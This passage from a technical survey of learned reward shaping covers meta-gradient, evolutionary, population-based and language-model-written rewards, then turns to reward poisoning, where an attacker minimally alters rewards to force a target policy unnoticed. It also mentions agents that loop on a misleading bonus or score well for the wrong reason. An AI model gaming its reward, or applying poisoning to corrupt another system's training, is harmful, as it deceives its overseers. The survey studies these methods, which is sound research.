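∇_φ J = E[ G_t (∂θ_t/∂φ)ᵀ ∇_θ log π_θ_t(a_t | s_t) ],

where G_t is the lifetime return from step t onwards. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, which is too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues go back only five updates, and they train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, to predict the task return in the rest of the lifetime. With h for the history so far,

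G_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n} + γⁿV(h_{t+n}).

The derivative still covers only the last few updates, but V accounts for their consequences, which may come many episodes later. Suppose the intrinsic reward leads the agent to try an unknown object, and the object turns out to be bad. That episode goes badly, but the reward network now has this in its memory and can steer the agent away from the object in later episodes. On average V is higher after such a visit, so the meta-gradient can favour such visits.

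The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a task and a random policy.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps (between 4 and 16, depending on the task) and update its policy on the intrinsic reward. Do this five times.
3. Adjust φ using the meta-gradient through these five updates, and adjust V to fit the task rewards that followed.
4. Carry on from the current policy until the lifetime ends, then return to the first step.

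Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated φ 200,000 times. In one of their smaller grid worlds, this comes to about 256 million steps over more than half a million lifetimes, while a new agent's lifetime there lasts at most 500 steps. The method therefore makes sense only for a designer who expects to train a great many agents on related tasks.

The lifetime objective also gives less weight to distant rewards than its name suggests. The outer discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a task reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value. Those 100 steps span at least ten episodes when an episode lasts up to 10 steps, but may span only one when it lasts up to 100.

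### What the learned reward encoded

The clearest of the four test tasks is Random ABC, a five-by-five room with three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object, and a lifetime has 50 episodes. At the start of each lifetime, the environment draws a value for each object, between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C.

An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. An agent that tries A once and C once, then keeps to the better of the two, earns about 0.40 per episode from the third episode on. The lifetime objective therefore favours trying both, whereas an objective that counts only the current episode favours C, because the first visit to A earns nothing on average.

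The learned reward produced almost exactly this strategy. In one lifetime, where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the intrinsic reward was highest for A in the first episode, then for whichever of A and C the agent had not yet visited, and then for A again. It was negative for B throughout, because B is not worth visiting in any lifetime.

In Empty Rooms, the agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to enter new cells until it found the goal, and after that only to return there. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward, either alone or with a bonus for rarely seen states. With the bonus, the agent kept leaving to explore after it had found the goal. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration at that point because every lifetime in training had exactly one goal.

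Key-Box adds a key that the agent must collect before it can open one of three boxes, and places everything at random in each episode. Collecting the key earns no task reward. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to a hand-designed strategy.

In the fourth task, A and C are worth 1 and −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes during the lifetime. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current choice. This made the policy more random, and the agent recovered faster once the values changed. The reward network could learn the schedule because the swap came at the same point in every lifetime. The experiment does not test how it would handle a change at an unpredictable time.

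When Zheng and colleagues removed the lifetime history from the method's inputs, performance fell badly, as one would expect in tasks where the right reward depends on what the agent has already found. Replacing the lifetime return with the episode return hurt performance in every task except Empty Rooms, where finding the goal earns reward within the same episode, so the agent does not have to sacrifice reward to explore.

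The comparisons with other rewards are uneven, because the baselines start every lifetime with no knowledge of the task distribution. They show that a reward function can store such knowledge, but not whether it is the best place to store it. Zheng and colleagues addressed that question by comparing the reward function with methods that transfer a policy.

### Reusing the reward with other agents

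RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts to each new task from its memory of the lifetime so far. MAML learns starting parameters from which a policy can adapt in a few updates. Both start a new lifetime with a policy that can already move around the grid, while an agent with a learned reward starts from a random policy. RL² did better than the learned reward overall, although the two ended at a similar level. The learned reward did better than MAML.

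The ranking of the methods changed when the agent's controls changed. In Random ABC, Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down. The transferred policies did poorly because they had learned which action to take. The learned reward, however, depends on how the agent's state changes, so it still worked. It also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for Q-learning agents, although Zheng and colleagues had trained it with a policy-gradient learner. RL² and MAML have no obvious way to transfer to either kind of agent.

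All these transfer tests used one small room with three objects. They show that a reward trained with one learner can also work for a different learner, although training the reward by differentiating through the first learner's updates does not guarantee this.

### Training the reward function by trial and error

The lifetime objective does not require a meta-gradient. Pappalardo and colleagues use a second agent whose actions are the rewards. This agent, too, has a recurrent memory of the lifetime and maximizes the task return across it. An intrinsic reward can affect behaviour only after the next policy update, so the second agent evaluates that reward without counting the task rewards that arrive before the update, which removes one source of noise.

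The experiments use MetaWorld, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each new policy trained for only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, which allowed two policy updates. The outer objective used dense, hand-designed task rewards, but the reward network's only inputs were whether the arm had succeeded and how quickly. After training, it could therefore work in a task with no dense reward.

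Each outer update used 30 training runs. Pappalardo and colleagues continued until performance had not improved for at least 200 outer updates, so those updates alone took at least 6,000 runs. They do not report the total number of runs.

In three tasks (reaching a position, closing a door and pressing a button), policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than policies trained on the dense reward. Training on the success signal alone achieved almost nothing. The learned reward worked as well for new positions of the door or button as for those used in training. When Pappalardo and colleagues trained one reward network on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, success rates fell considerably, although the policies still improved somewhat.

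These results cover only very early learning. A dense reward that does worse after two updates might do better after two hundred, and the learned reward had already been trained over thousands of earlier runs. In a variant, the network rated each action directly instead of giving rewards for the agent to add up. This variant did slightly better, though the difference was significant in only some of the tests, so a reward may not be the best quantity to learn.

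### Evolving the shaping weights

An evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate reward. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of search when the designer can see nothing else. Their example is an agent that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. The developer can record everything while the agent trains in a sandbox, but a client who tests it on a copy of a real network may reveal only the final result. The goal is a reward that makes the policy work in environments it has not trained in, rather than one that speeds up learning.

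The method, GERS, adds a weighted sum of state and action features to the task reward:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_i φ_i f_i(s, a).

It searches for the weights with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution and ranks them by score. It then moves and reshapes the distribution so that candidates like the best ones become more likely.

Each generation has 60 candidates. For each candidate, PPO trains a policy for 81,920 steps in one standard environment. The candidate's score is the policy's average task return in 25 other environments, where two physical properties, such as mass and friction, range from 0.1 to 3 times their usual values. All 60 policies continue from the best policy of the previous generation, because starting each from scratch would take far too long. The first generation starts from a policy trained on the task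 reward for 30 million steps.

A full search has 100 generations, or 6,000 short training runs, and takes about 490 million steps. Domain randomization, the usual alternative, trains directly on all 26 environments and takes 50 million steps. The returns below are averages over five trials in 100 new environments.

| Simulated robot | Task reward, one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
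| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Usaratniwart and colleagues report that none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With five trials per method, none could have been, because the lowest p-value their rank test can produce is 0.0079 and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. The comparisons between GERS and the baseline on the pendulum and the Hopper reached that minimum, so every GERS trial beat every baseline trial on those two tasks.

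The cause of the improvement is much less certain. GERS trains 60 policies per generation and keeps the one that does best in the altered environments. Selecting from as many policies trained with an unchanged reward might also help, since some would do better than others by chance. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this comparison. CMA-ES also never settled on a set of weights, which they attribute to short training runs that make the ranking of candidates unreliable. Longer runs would make the ranking more reliable but might overfit the policies to the standard environment.

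Passing policies on also means that, by the end, the best policy has trained under a hundred different rewards in succession. A new agent trained only on the last of these rewards might not perform as well.

### Evolving rewards inside one training run

Population-based training does away with separate training runs. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The task reward is for winning, so it arrives only once per game, after thousands of actions, and agents trained on it alone learned nothing.

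The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag. Each agent trains on its own table of rewards, with one reward for each kind of event. From time to time, the outer procedure compares an agent with another from the population and uses their recent results to estimate which would win. If one is clearly weaker, it copies the other's policy, reward table and learning settings. Each copied reward and setting has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The agent then plays at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

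The search therefore takes one training run of a population of 30, with no separate evaluation runs. However, it evaluates each candidate reward only briefly, on a policy trained mostly with other rewards.

The resulting agents won more often than strong human players, on maps that neither had seen before. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers who practised against one fixed pair for twelve hours won only a quarter of their games. An agent that trained against copies of itself with the game's standard points stopped improving before it reached the level of strong human players.

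That last comparison does not isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, because the stronger agents also had varied opponents, evolving learning settings and a memory system that worked on two timescales. The failure of the agents trained only on winning is better evidence about rewards. It shows that some denser reward was necessary, but not that evolution had to find it.

### Reward code written by language models

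Most designers still write rewards by hand. In a 2023 survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not optimal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to do this trial and error. Earlier evolutionary searches mostly tuned numbers inside a template that a person supplied, but a language model can also add terms, remove them and change their form.

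Eureka starts with a description of the task in words, the source code of the simulated environment without its reward, and a fitness function that scores a trained policy. The loop has four steps.

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. PPO trains a policy on each one that runs, and the fitness function scores the results.
3. For the best reward, a program lists the value of each reward term, and the fitness, at several points during training.
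4. The language model reads these figures along with the code and writes 16 revised versions.

The figures in the third step help the model find the cause of a poor score. For instance, a term that hardly changes during training may be giving the policy nothing to learn from. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the fitness scores, performance on nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6% on average. Revision also helped more than extra drafts, as two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than one round of 32.

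For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the loop five times with five rounds each, for up to 400 training runs in total. This was feasible because the simulator runs on graphics processors, up to a thousand times as fast as older simulators. The search tests far fewer candidates than Singh and colleagues' exhaustive searches because the language model's knowledge of code and physics rules out most of the useless ones.

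Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by the environments' expert designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

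The experts had an advantage in the comparison because PPO used settings that suited their rewards. Eureka also had an advantage, since it chose its rewards using the same fitness function used to compare the results, whereas the experts may have had other aims or made fewer attempts.

Eureka did even better when it started from an expert's reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. In a harder test, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen between its fingers. It first trained on turning the pen to random positions, then on spinning it, with the same reward. Without the first stage, it could not complete a single turn.

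The code is readable, but a reader cannot rely on the names in it. One published example, for turning an object to a target position, subtracts an "angular velocity penalty" of

0.2 · exp(−5(v − 0.5))

whenever the object's speed of rotation v is above 0.5. The name suggests a penalty for spinning too fast. In fact the penalty is largest just above the threshold and has fallen by more than 99% at a speed of 1.5, so an object that spins fast costs the policy almost nothing. Nothing in the loop checks whether a term does what its name suggests.

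These results are an early baseline, since Eureka used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and language models have become much better at writing code since then. Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey lists shaping with foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) as one of twelve families of methods. A better model should need fewer attempts, but the loop still has to train a policy to find out how well a reward works.

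### What the searches select for

All these methods judge a reward by the behaviour it produces, but they measure that behaviour at different times and in different ways.

| Method | What the outer loop adjusts | What it scores | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | a recurrent reward network | task return over the lifetime | over 500,000 short lifetimes in Random ABC |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | a recurrent reward network | dense task return over the lifetime | at least 6,000 |
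| Usaratniwart and colleagues | weights on state and action features | task return in 25 other environments | 6,000 short runs from inherited policies |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 13 event rewards and the learning settings | estimated chance of beating another agent | one, with 30 agents |
| Ma and colleagues | the code of the reward function | fitness of the trained policy | up to 400 per task |

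Only the two lifetime objectives directly favour faster learning. In the other three, speed matters only because training time is limited. GERS favours whatever improves a trained policy within 81,920 steps. The Capture the Flag population favours agents that are currently winning against opponents that are also changing.

When Ma and colleagues evaluated the final rewards, they saved ten versions of each policy during training and used the best. A policy that reaches its peak early therefore scores the same as one that reaches it at the end. A later collapse doesn't lower the score either. A designer who wants a reward that speeds up learning has to make the score depend on speed, for example by averaging over the saved versions instead of taking the best.

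The score also has to describe the task correctly. In Capture the Flag this is easy, because the rules of the game define winning. For a robot, somebody has to write the fitness function. It can be as simple as a sparse reward, but any mistake in it affects the choice of reward as well as the evaluation of the policy. In the two-handed tasks, the fitness function records only success or failure, so a reward that leads to violent movements scores as well as one that leads to gentle ones. With up to 400 training runs to choose from, the search has many chances to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason.

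Ma and colleagues recognize that a fitness function may not fully match what people want, and they tested an alternative on a simulated humanoid learning to run. After each round, a person described what was wrong with the movement, and the language model used the description to revise the reward. The resulting runner was slightly slower than the one from the automatic search. They showed videos of both to 20 people who had not taken part, and a large majority preferred the slower one, which had a safer and more stable gait.

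## Learning how much to use a supplied shaping reward

Designers often know what to reward or penalize, but not by how much. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent learning to play the video game Doom. The agent should be rewarded for picking up items and penalized for losing health, but no rule gives the amounts, so designers try many versions. Bilevel optimization can replace this trial and error. A person supplies a shaping reward f of unknown quality, and the algorithm learns how much of it to use by solving an outer problem.

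The training reward is then

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) · f(s, a),

where z_φ is the shaping weight, a learned function with parameters φ. A weight of 1 adds the hint as supplied, a weight of 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. The outer problem chooses φ to maximize the task return J(θ(φ)). GERS also learned weights on supplied features, but each weight was the same in every state. Hu and colleagues' method, BiPaRS (bilevel optimization of parameterized reward shaping), lets the weight vary with the state and action, since a hint may be right in some situations and wrong in others.

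If f is never zero, suitable weights in the outer problem can turn it into any reward. For example, a weight of 30 adds 3 to the reward where f is 0.1. The method is then as flexible as LIRPG, and the supplied reward matters mainly because it determines where the search starts.

### Three estimates of the gradient

Hu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the task return with respect to the weight parameters is

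∇_φ J = E[ ∇_φ log π_θ(a | s) · Q^π(s, a) ],

where Q^π counts only task reward. This is the ordinary policy gradient with φ in place of θ. To use it, the designer has to know how the action probabilities change with φ, which affects them only through training. Hu and colleagues propose three approximations.

*Explicit mapping* gives the policy the weights as an extra input, next to the state. The chain rule then yields

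∇_φ log π_θ(a | s, z) = ∇_z log π_θ(a | s, z) · ∇_φ z_φ(s),

and the cost grows only with m, the number of parameters in φ. However, f appears nowhere in this formula. The estimate measures how the current policy would act if it saw different weights, not how training on a different reward would change the policy. The two match only if the policy has learned to respond to the weights in the right way, and it may not have, because the weights are a function of the state and so tell it nothing new.

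*Meta-gradient learning* applies LIRPG's one-step derivative to the weights. For a single episode,

∂θ′/∂φ ≈ α Σ_i ∇_θ log π_θ(a_i | s_i) [ Σ_{j≥i} γ^{j−i} f(s_j, a_j) ∇_φ z_φ(s_j, a_j) ]ᵀ.

The factor f is the only change from LIRPG's formula. It scales each step's effect on the weights by the size of the hint, so a step with a hint of zero has no effect. BiPaRS also runs the updated policy to collect fresh experience for the outer step, while LIRPG reuses the old episode. The matrix ∂θ′/∂φ has n · m entries for a policy with n parameters, but the program can avoid building it by first multiplying the task gradient at θ′ by each ∇_θ log π_θ(a_i | s_i), which gives one number per sample. The computation per sample then grows with n + m instead of n · m. With 10,000 parameters in each network, that is 20,000 instead of 100 million.

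*Incremental meta-gradient learning* takes into account that the old policy also depended on earlier weights. It keeps a running estimate h of ∂θ/∂φ, which starts at zero, and updates it by

h ← (I + αH) h + αB,

where αB is the one-step derivative above and H is the sum of Q̂(s_i, a_i) ∇²_θ log π_θ(a_i | s_i) over the samples. If the policy has converged, H has only negative eigenvalues and α is small, repeating this update brings h to −H⁻¹B. That is the implicit gradient, so the method connects the one-step derivative with the one at convergence.

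It also requires by far the most computation of the three, because Hu and colleagues put the computation for the second derivatives at n³ per sample. They suggest approximating H from first derivatives, using a small policy network, or leaving H out. For the largest of their tasks, a simulated humanoid, they used a small network and left H out. Without H, the update only adds each new one-step derivative to the old ones, so derivatives from policies the agent abandoned long ago keep their full weight.

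### Helpful, harmful and random hints

The two-action problem shows how the outer step handles a bad hint. The task rewards are 1 and 0, and f gives 2 for the bad action. With z = 1, the training rewards are 1 and 2, and a single policy step lowers the probability of the good action from 0.5 to 0.38. The derivative of the task return with respect to z is −0.24, so the outer step lowers the weight. Lowering it past zero improves the return further. One policy step gives the good action a probability of 0.62 at z = 0 and 0.82 at z = −1, where the training rewards are 1 and −2. With a negative weight, a reliably wrong hint is therefore as useful as a reliably right one.

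Hu and colleagues tested learned weights for a shaping reward in cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. The helpful shaping reward was 0.1 for every push that reduced the pole's lean. All methods used PPO as the learner, and results were averaged over 20 runs. When the agent could only push left or right with a fixed force, PPO without the shaping reward levelled off at about 170 steps per episode, while every method that used it came close to 200. When the agent could choose the force, the methods differed little. Adding the shaping reward directly worked about as well as learning a weight for it. The learned weights started at 1 and stayed positive. With a variable force, their average rose to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and 1.8 with the incremental version.

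The harmful hint was −0.1 for the same corrective pushes. Agents that simply added it did poorly throughout, as did agents using dynamic potential-based advice, which converts an arbitrary reward into a potential. The weights in BiPaRS turned negative. With a variable force, the explicit mapping version of BiPaRS reached 130 steps, and the other two versions reached about 180, close to PPO without a hint. With a fixed force, those two ended above PPO's level. When Hu and colleagues trained new policies using the learned weights from the start, the policies improved much faster and ended up better than PPO without a hint.

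Hu and colleagues set the learning rate of the weights 50 times as high for the harmful hint as for the helpful one, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. The experiments therefore do not show that one learning rate works for a hint of unknown quality, and a designer who already knew that the hint was harmful could reverse its sign by hand. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between adaptation speed and the learner's stability as unresolved for dynamic shaping in general.

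A third shaping reward was random, with values between −1 and 1. With a fixed force, all three versions of BiPaRS reached about 150 steps, which was better than the other shaping methods but worse than the 170 steps of PPO without a shaping reward.

In five MuJoCo tasks, the shaping reward encouraged the agent to keep its average torque below 0.25, which usually conflicts with moving well. In Hopper, the meta-gradient versions did far better than the comparison methods. Their torque fell at first and then rose again, which Hu and colleagues interpret as following the shaping reward and then acting against it. They warn that the scores may be below the state of the art because the shaping reward makes the task harder to learn. The test shows that BiPaRS can limit the harm from a bad shaping reward, but it does not show that adding this one was worthwhile.

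The torque limit came from earlier work on safety, where the agent had to respect it. BiPaRS learned to override it because the outer objective contained only the original task reward. A designer who needs low torque has to include it in r, because BiPaRS can disregard anything that appears only in f.

### One global weight or many local ones

In the first two cartpole tests, the hint was either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, and the learned weights varied only slightly between states. Hu and colleagues therefore tried replacing the weight function with a single number. With a variable force, this simpler method learned better and faster than all the others, for both the helpful and the harmful hint. This is probably because every step in every state provides evidence about the same number, while a weight function has to learn the same weight in many states and makes different errors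 in each.

In the next experiment, the shaping reward was correct in half of the situations. A corrective push earned 0.1 when the pole leaned right and −0.1 when it leaned left. This time BiPaRS did best, and the single weight performed worse than before.

A single weight cannot make full use of such a hint. Suppose the agent faces the two-action problem in two equally common states, and the hint favours the good action in the first state and the bad action in the second. Any nonzero weight helps in one state and hurts equally in the other, measured in training reward. The best single weight is zero, so the agent gains nothing from the hint. With a weight of 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, the hint helps in both.

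The weights that BiPaRS learned do not match this pattern cleanly. Hu and colleagues plotted the weights for 100 states with different cart positions and pole angles, and the weights varied considerably with both. The hint's quality depends only on which way the pole leans, so the variation with cart position must have another cause. It may be noise, or a weight may be more useful near the edge of the track. The plotted weights also came from explicit mapping, whose gradient does not contain the hint.

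### BARFI and the penalty on the discount factor

BARFI, the method that uses the implicit gradient, learns a more general mixture:

r̂(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r(s, a) + φ₃(s) · f(s, a).

Here φ₃ is the shaping weight, φ₂ rescales the task reward, and φ₁ is a free term like LIRPG's intrinsic reward. BARFI also learns the discount factor γ̂ with which the agent trains. The outer problem is to

maximize J(θ(φ, γ̂)) − λγ̂,

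where λ sets the size of the penalty on the discount factor.

Gupta and colleagues add the penalty because the rest of the objective does not favour fast learning, so a mixture that leaves out the supplied shaping reward can score as well as one that uses it. Favouring dense rewards would not solve this, because a dense reward can also be uninformative.

If an agent with a low discount factor still earns a high task return, the training reward must indicate the correct action almost immediately. In the corridor with the task reward alone, an agent with γ̂ = 0 has a reason to step right only in the last cell before the goal. Its task return would fall sharply, so the outer problem has to keep γ̂ high. If the training reward is given for every step to the right, γ̂ can fall to zero without lowering the task return. In the extreme case, the training reward is close to Q\*, and the agent need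 only choose the action with the highest immediate reward.

Sowerby and colleagues' subjective discount uses the same idea, but BARFI's agents actually train with the lower discount. The lowest subjective discount did not give the fastest learning, so a larger penalty may not always help.

The penalty also trades task return against speed. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tasks, the highest possible return is 1 and λ is 0.25. Lowering γ̂ from 0.99 to 0.5 then improves the outer objective about as much as gaining a tenth of the maximum return. In principle, a worse policy with a lower discount factor could therefore score better on the outer objective.

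Gupta and colleagues show that a flexible mixture can also correct errors in the learner. The usual policy-gradient update leaves out a factor of γᵗ, so it is not the exact gradient of the discounted return. With γ̂ = 0 and a suitable training reward, the same update rule gives the exact gradient. The required reward is the action value multiplied by the ratio of discounted to undiscounted visits to that state and action. This reward changes with the policy and contains the values the agent is trying to learn, so the result proves that such a reward exists but does not give an easy way to find it.

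### BARFI with good and bad hints

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI in a version of CartPole with a maximum return of 500. The helpful hint gave the agent 5 for choosing the same action as a standard controller tuned to balance the pole, and −1 otherwise. The misaligned hint reversed both signs. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the task reward is 1 at the top. One hint rewarded pushing in the direction of travel, which builds up energy, and the other rewarded speed, which is only loosely related to success.

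| Average task return | CartPole, helpful hint | CartPole, misaligned hint | MountainCar, energy hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.90 ± 0.1 |
| Plain addition | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.63 ± 0.1 |
| Potential-based form | 8.98 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. It had little or no disadvantage when the hint was good. With the misaligned hint in CartPole, it scored 475.5, compared with 9.04 for plain addition. With the usual task reward of 1 per step, plain addition gives the agent −4 when it acts like the controller and 2 when it does not, so the agent learns to avoid the actions that balance the pole.

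The results for the potential-based form are misleading, because three of the four hints depend on the action. Gupta and colleagues used γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a), which does not have the usual guarantee. Because the terms telescope, this form subtracts f(s, a) from the return that follows each action. A potential that depends only on the state would subtract the same amount for every action in that state. The helpful hint instead subtracts 5 from the return of the controller's action and adds 1 to the return of the alternative, so it pushes the agent towards the wrong action. The misaligned hint has the opposite effect, which explains its perfect score.

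The speed hint depends only on the state, so its score of zero needs another explanation. Gupta and colleagues prove that genuine potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so such shaping would not help an agent that never reaches the top.

One test of BARFI uses a small grid world with a misleading shaping reward. Reaching the goal earns 100 and ends the episode, but the shaping reward gives 50 each time the agent enters the centre. An agent that re-entered the centre every second step could collect about 2,500 in discounted reward if the episode never ended. When the shaping reward was simply added to the task reward, the agent looped around the centre and failed to solve the task. BARFI also added the two rewards this way for the first 150 episodes to collect data, then learned weights that made entering the centre a penalty.

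In another version, the supplied shaping reward pulled the agent backward near the start but guided it correctly near the goal. The learned weights cancelled the shaping reward near the start and kept it near the goal.

A test with the simulated runner HalfCheetah used one weight for the whole task. The task reward was forward movement, and the supplied term was a penalty for torque. With the standard penalty, agents learned to run under both plain addition and BARFI. With a penalty four times as large, only agents trained with BARFI or its stored-update version made progress. As with the torque limit in BiPaRS, the outer objective did not include torque, so the result is an improvement only if the designer does not care about torque either.

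BARFI replaces reward tuning with the tuning of other settings. For the grid world, Gupta and colleagues list 14 settings for BARFI and four for the basic policy-gradient method. They found that the learning rates of the policy and the reward had a large influence and that most other settings mattered less. The experiments used 15 to 16 years of single-thread computing time in total.

### Several reward terms, and language models

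When given several hints, BiPaRS learns a separate weight for each hint in every state. Hu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, automatic successive reinforcement learning, which learns one weight per hint and requires the weights to add up to 1. That method assumes that every hint is helpful. Zeng and colleagues treat the BiPaRS problem as an instance of general bilevel reinforcement learning because the weights are parameters of the training reward.

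Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train for several objectives at once, such as accuracy and brevity. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) treats the choice of reward weights as a bilevel problem and solves it greedily. At each step, it searches for the weights that give the best average over the objectives after the next update.

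A short calculation shows what such a rule favours. Let J_i be the return on objective i, and let the policy take a plain gradient step on the weighted sum, θ′ = θ + α Σ_i w_i ∇J_i. To first order, the effect of the weight w_i on the total return is

∂/∂w_i Σ_j J_j(θ′) ≈ α ∇J_i · Σ_j ∇J_j.

An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the total. Suppose the gradients of two objectives are (2, 0) and (0, 1). They do not conflict, but the derivative is 4α for the first and α for the second, so the rule favours whichever objective can improve faster at the moment. Like LIRPG, the rule has a short horizon, so an objective that takes a long time to learn may get little weight early on.

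The outer objective also differs from the one in BiPaRS. It is the average of the same objectives that the weights apply to, with no separate task reward. Learning the weights can change how much each objective influences training, but it cannot show that one of the objectives was a mistake, because every objective counts towards the final score.

Two papers from 2026 apply the same structure to other parts of language-model training. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) learns weights for the data sets used to train a reward model. The outer problem is to find weights that give a good trade-off between the reward model's results on several validation sets, each for a different quality. Higher-quality data sets and those closer to the target preferences should then get more weight. The weights affect the reward before any policy trains on it.

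*MetaOPD* (2026) learns a weight for each token when a student model trains on a teacher's feedback about the student's own responses. It first makes a trial update of the student and measures the loss on validation data. It then adjusts the weights by a one-step meta-gradient and makes the real update with the new weights held fixed. The weights apply to the teacher's signal instead of a reward, but the same choice between global and local weights arises. *MetaOPD* penalizes departures from uniform weights, so a token gets its own weight only if the evidence is strong enough. The same kind of penalty could help BiPaRS when a hint is equally good everywhere.

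### What the designer can read from a weight

Hu and colleagues suggest that designers can use learned weights to judge how good their shaping rewards are. This works well with a single weight. If the weight falls from 1 to −0.5, the designer learns that reversing the shaping reward helped the agent, and can recheck the reasoning behind it. A free-form reward such as LIRPG's is much harder to interpret because it doesn't test a specific idea of the designer's. Zheng and colleagues' recordings of LIRPG's reward showed little more than that it varied during play.

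A weight reflects how useful the hint was to one learner at one stage of training, so a hint may describe the task correctly and still have a low weight. A learned reward can also act as a step size, so a weight may rise only because the agent benefits from larger updates. This could explain some of the increase from 1 to 1.8 in cartpole. Where f is zero, the weight has no effect on the reward, so its value there is uninformative.

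Weights that vary from state to state lose much of the advantage. A designer has to read a whole map of weights and multiply each by the hint to see what the agent received. BARFI's free term makes this harder because it can change the training reward in the same way as the weight. In the grid world, a weight of −1 at the centre turns the bonus of 50 into a penalty of 50. A weight of 0 and a free term of −50 give the same training reward, but a designer looking at the weights might conclude that the hint is harmful in the first case and irrelevant in the second. For the hint that was wrong only near the start, Gupta and colleagues plotted the task reward plus the weighted hint, without the free term or the learned scaling of the task reward. A designer would have to plot the complete reward to see what the agent trained on.

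## Changing a reward as little as possible to induce a target policy

Sometimes the designer already knows which policy the agent should follow and needs a reward that leads to it. Many rewards can lead to the same policy, and one way to choose among them is to take the reward r̂ closest to the original reward r. This makes sense if every change costs the designer something, as when the designer pays a person for good behaviour. The outer problem then minimizes the size of the change instead of maximizing the task return J.

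Zhang and Parkes studied this problem in 2008 under the name policy teaching, and continued the work with Chen in 2009. In their setting, an interested party offers an agent incentives to influence its policy. Later papers present the same optimization problem as a security threat, in which an attacker alters the rewards and wants the changes to go unnoticed.

### Writing the problem with action values

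Let π⁺ be the target policy and ε > 0 a margin. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (a different Ma from Eureka's), require the target action to beat every other action by at least ε in every state. If the agent's estimates of the rewards and the dynamics are exact, the problem is to

minimize over r̂ and Q̂: ‖r̂ − r‖

subject to Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Q̂(s′, π⁺(s′)) for every s and a,

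Q̂(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + ε for every s and every a other than π⁺(s).

The first constraint is the Bellman equation with the target action's value in place of the maximum, which is valid because the second constraint makes the target action the best one. Without the maximum, both constraints are linear in r̂ and Q̂. The usual measures of distance are convex, so standard software finds the best solution without an outer gradient or any training runs.

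Ma and colleagues prove that a solution always exists by constructing a reward that does not depend on r. It gives (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for any other action. Every state then has value ε under the target policy, and a single deviation from that policy lowers the return by exactly ε.

Changing the dynamics instead of the rewards is harder. For instance, if all rewards are equal, no change in the dynamics can make one policy better than another. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic et al., 2020) allows changes to both. This can reduce the total cost, but the problem is generally no longer convex, because the dynamics determine how often the agent visits each state.

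### One state and two actions

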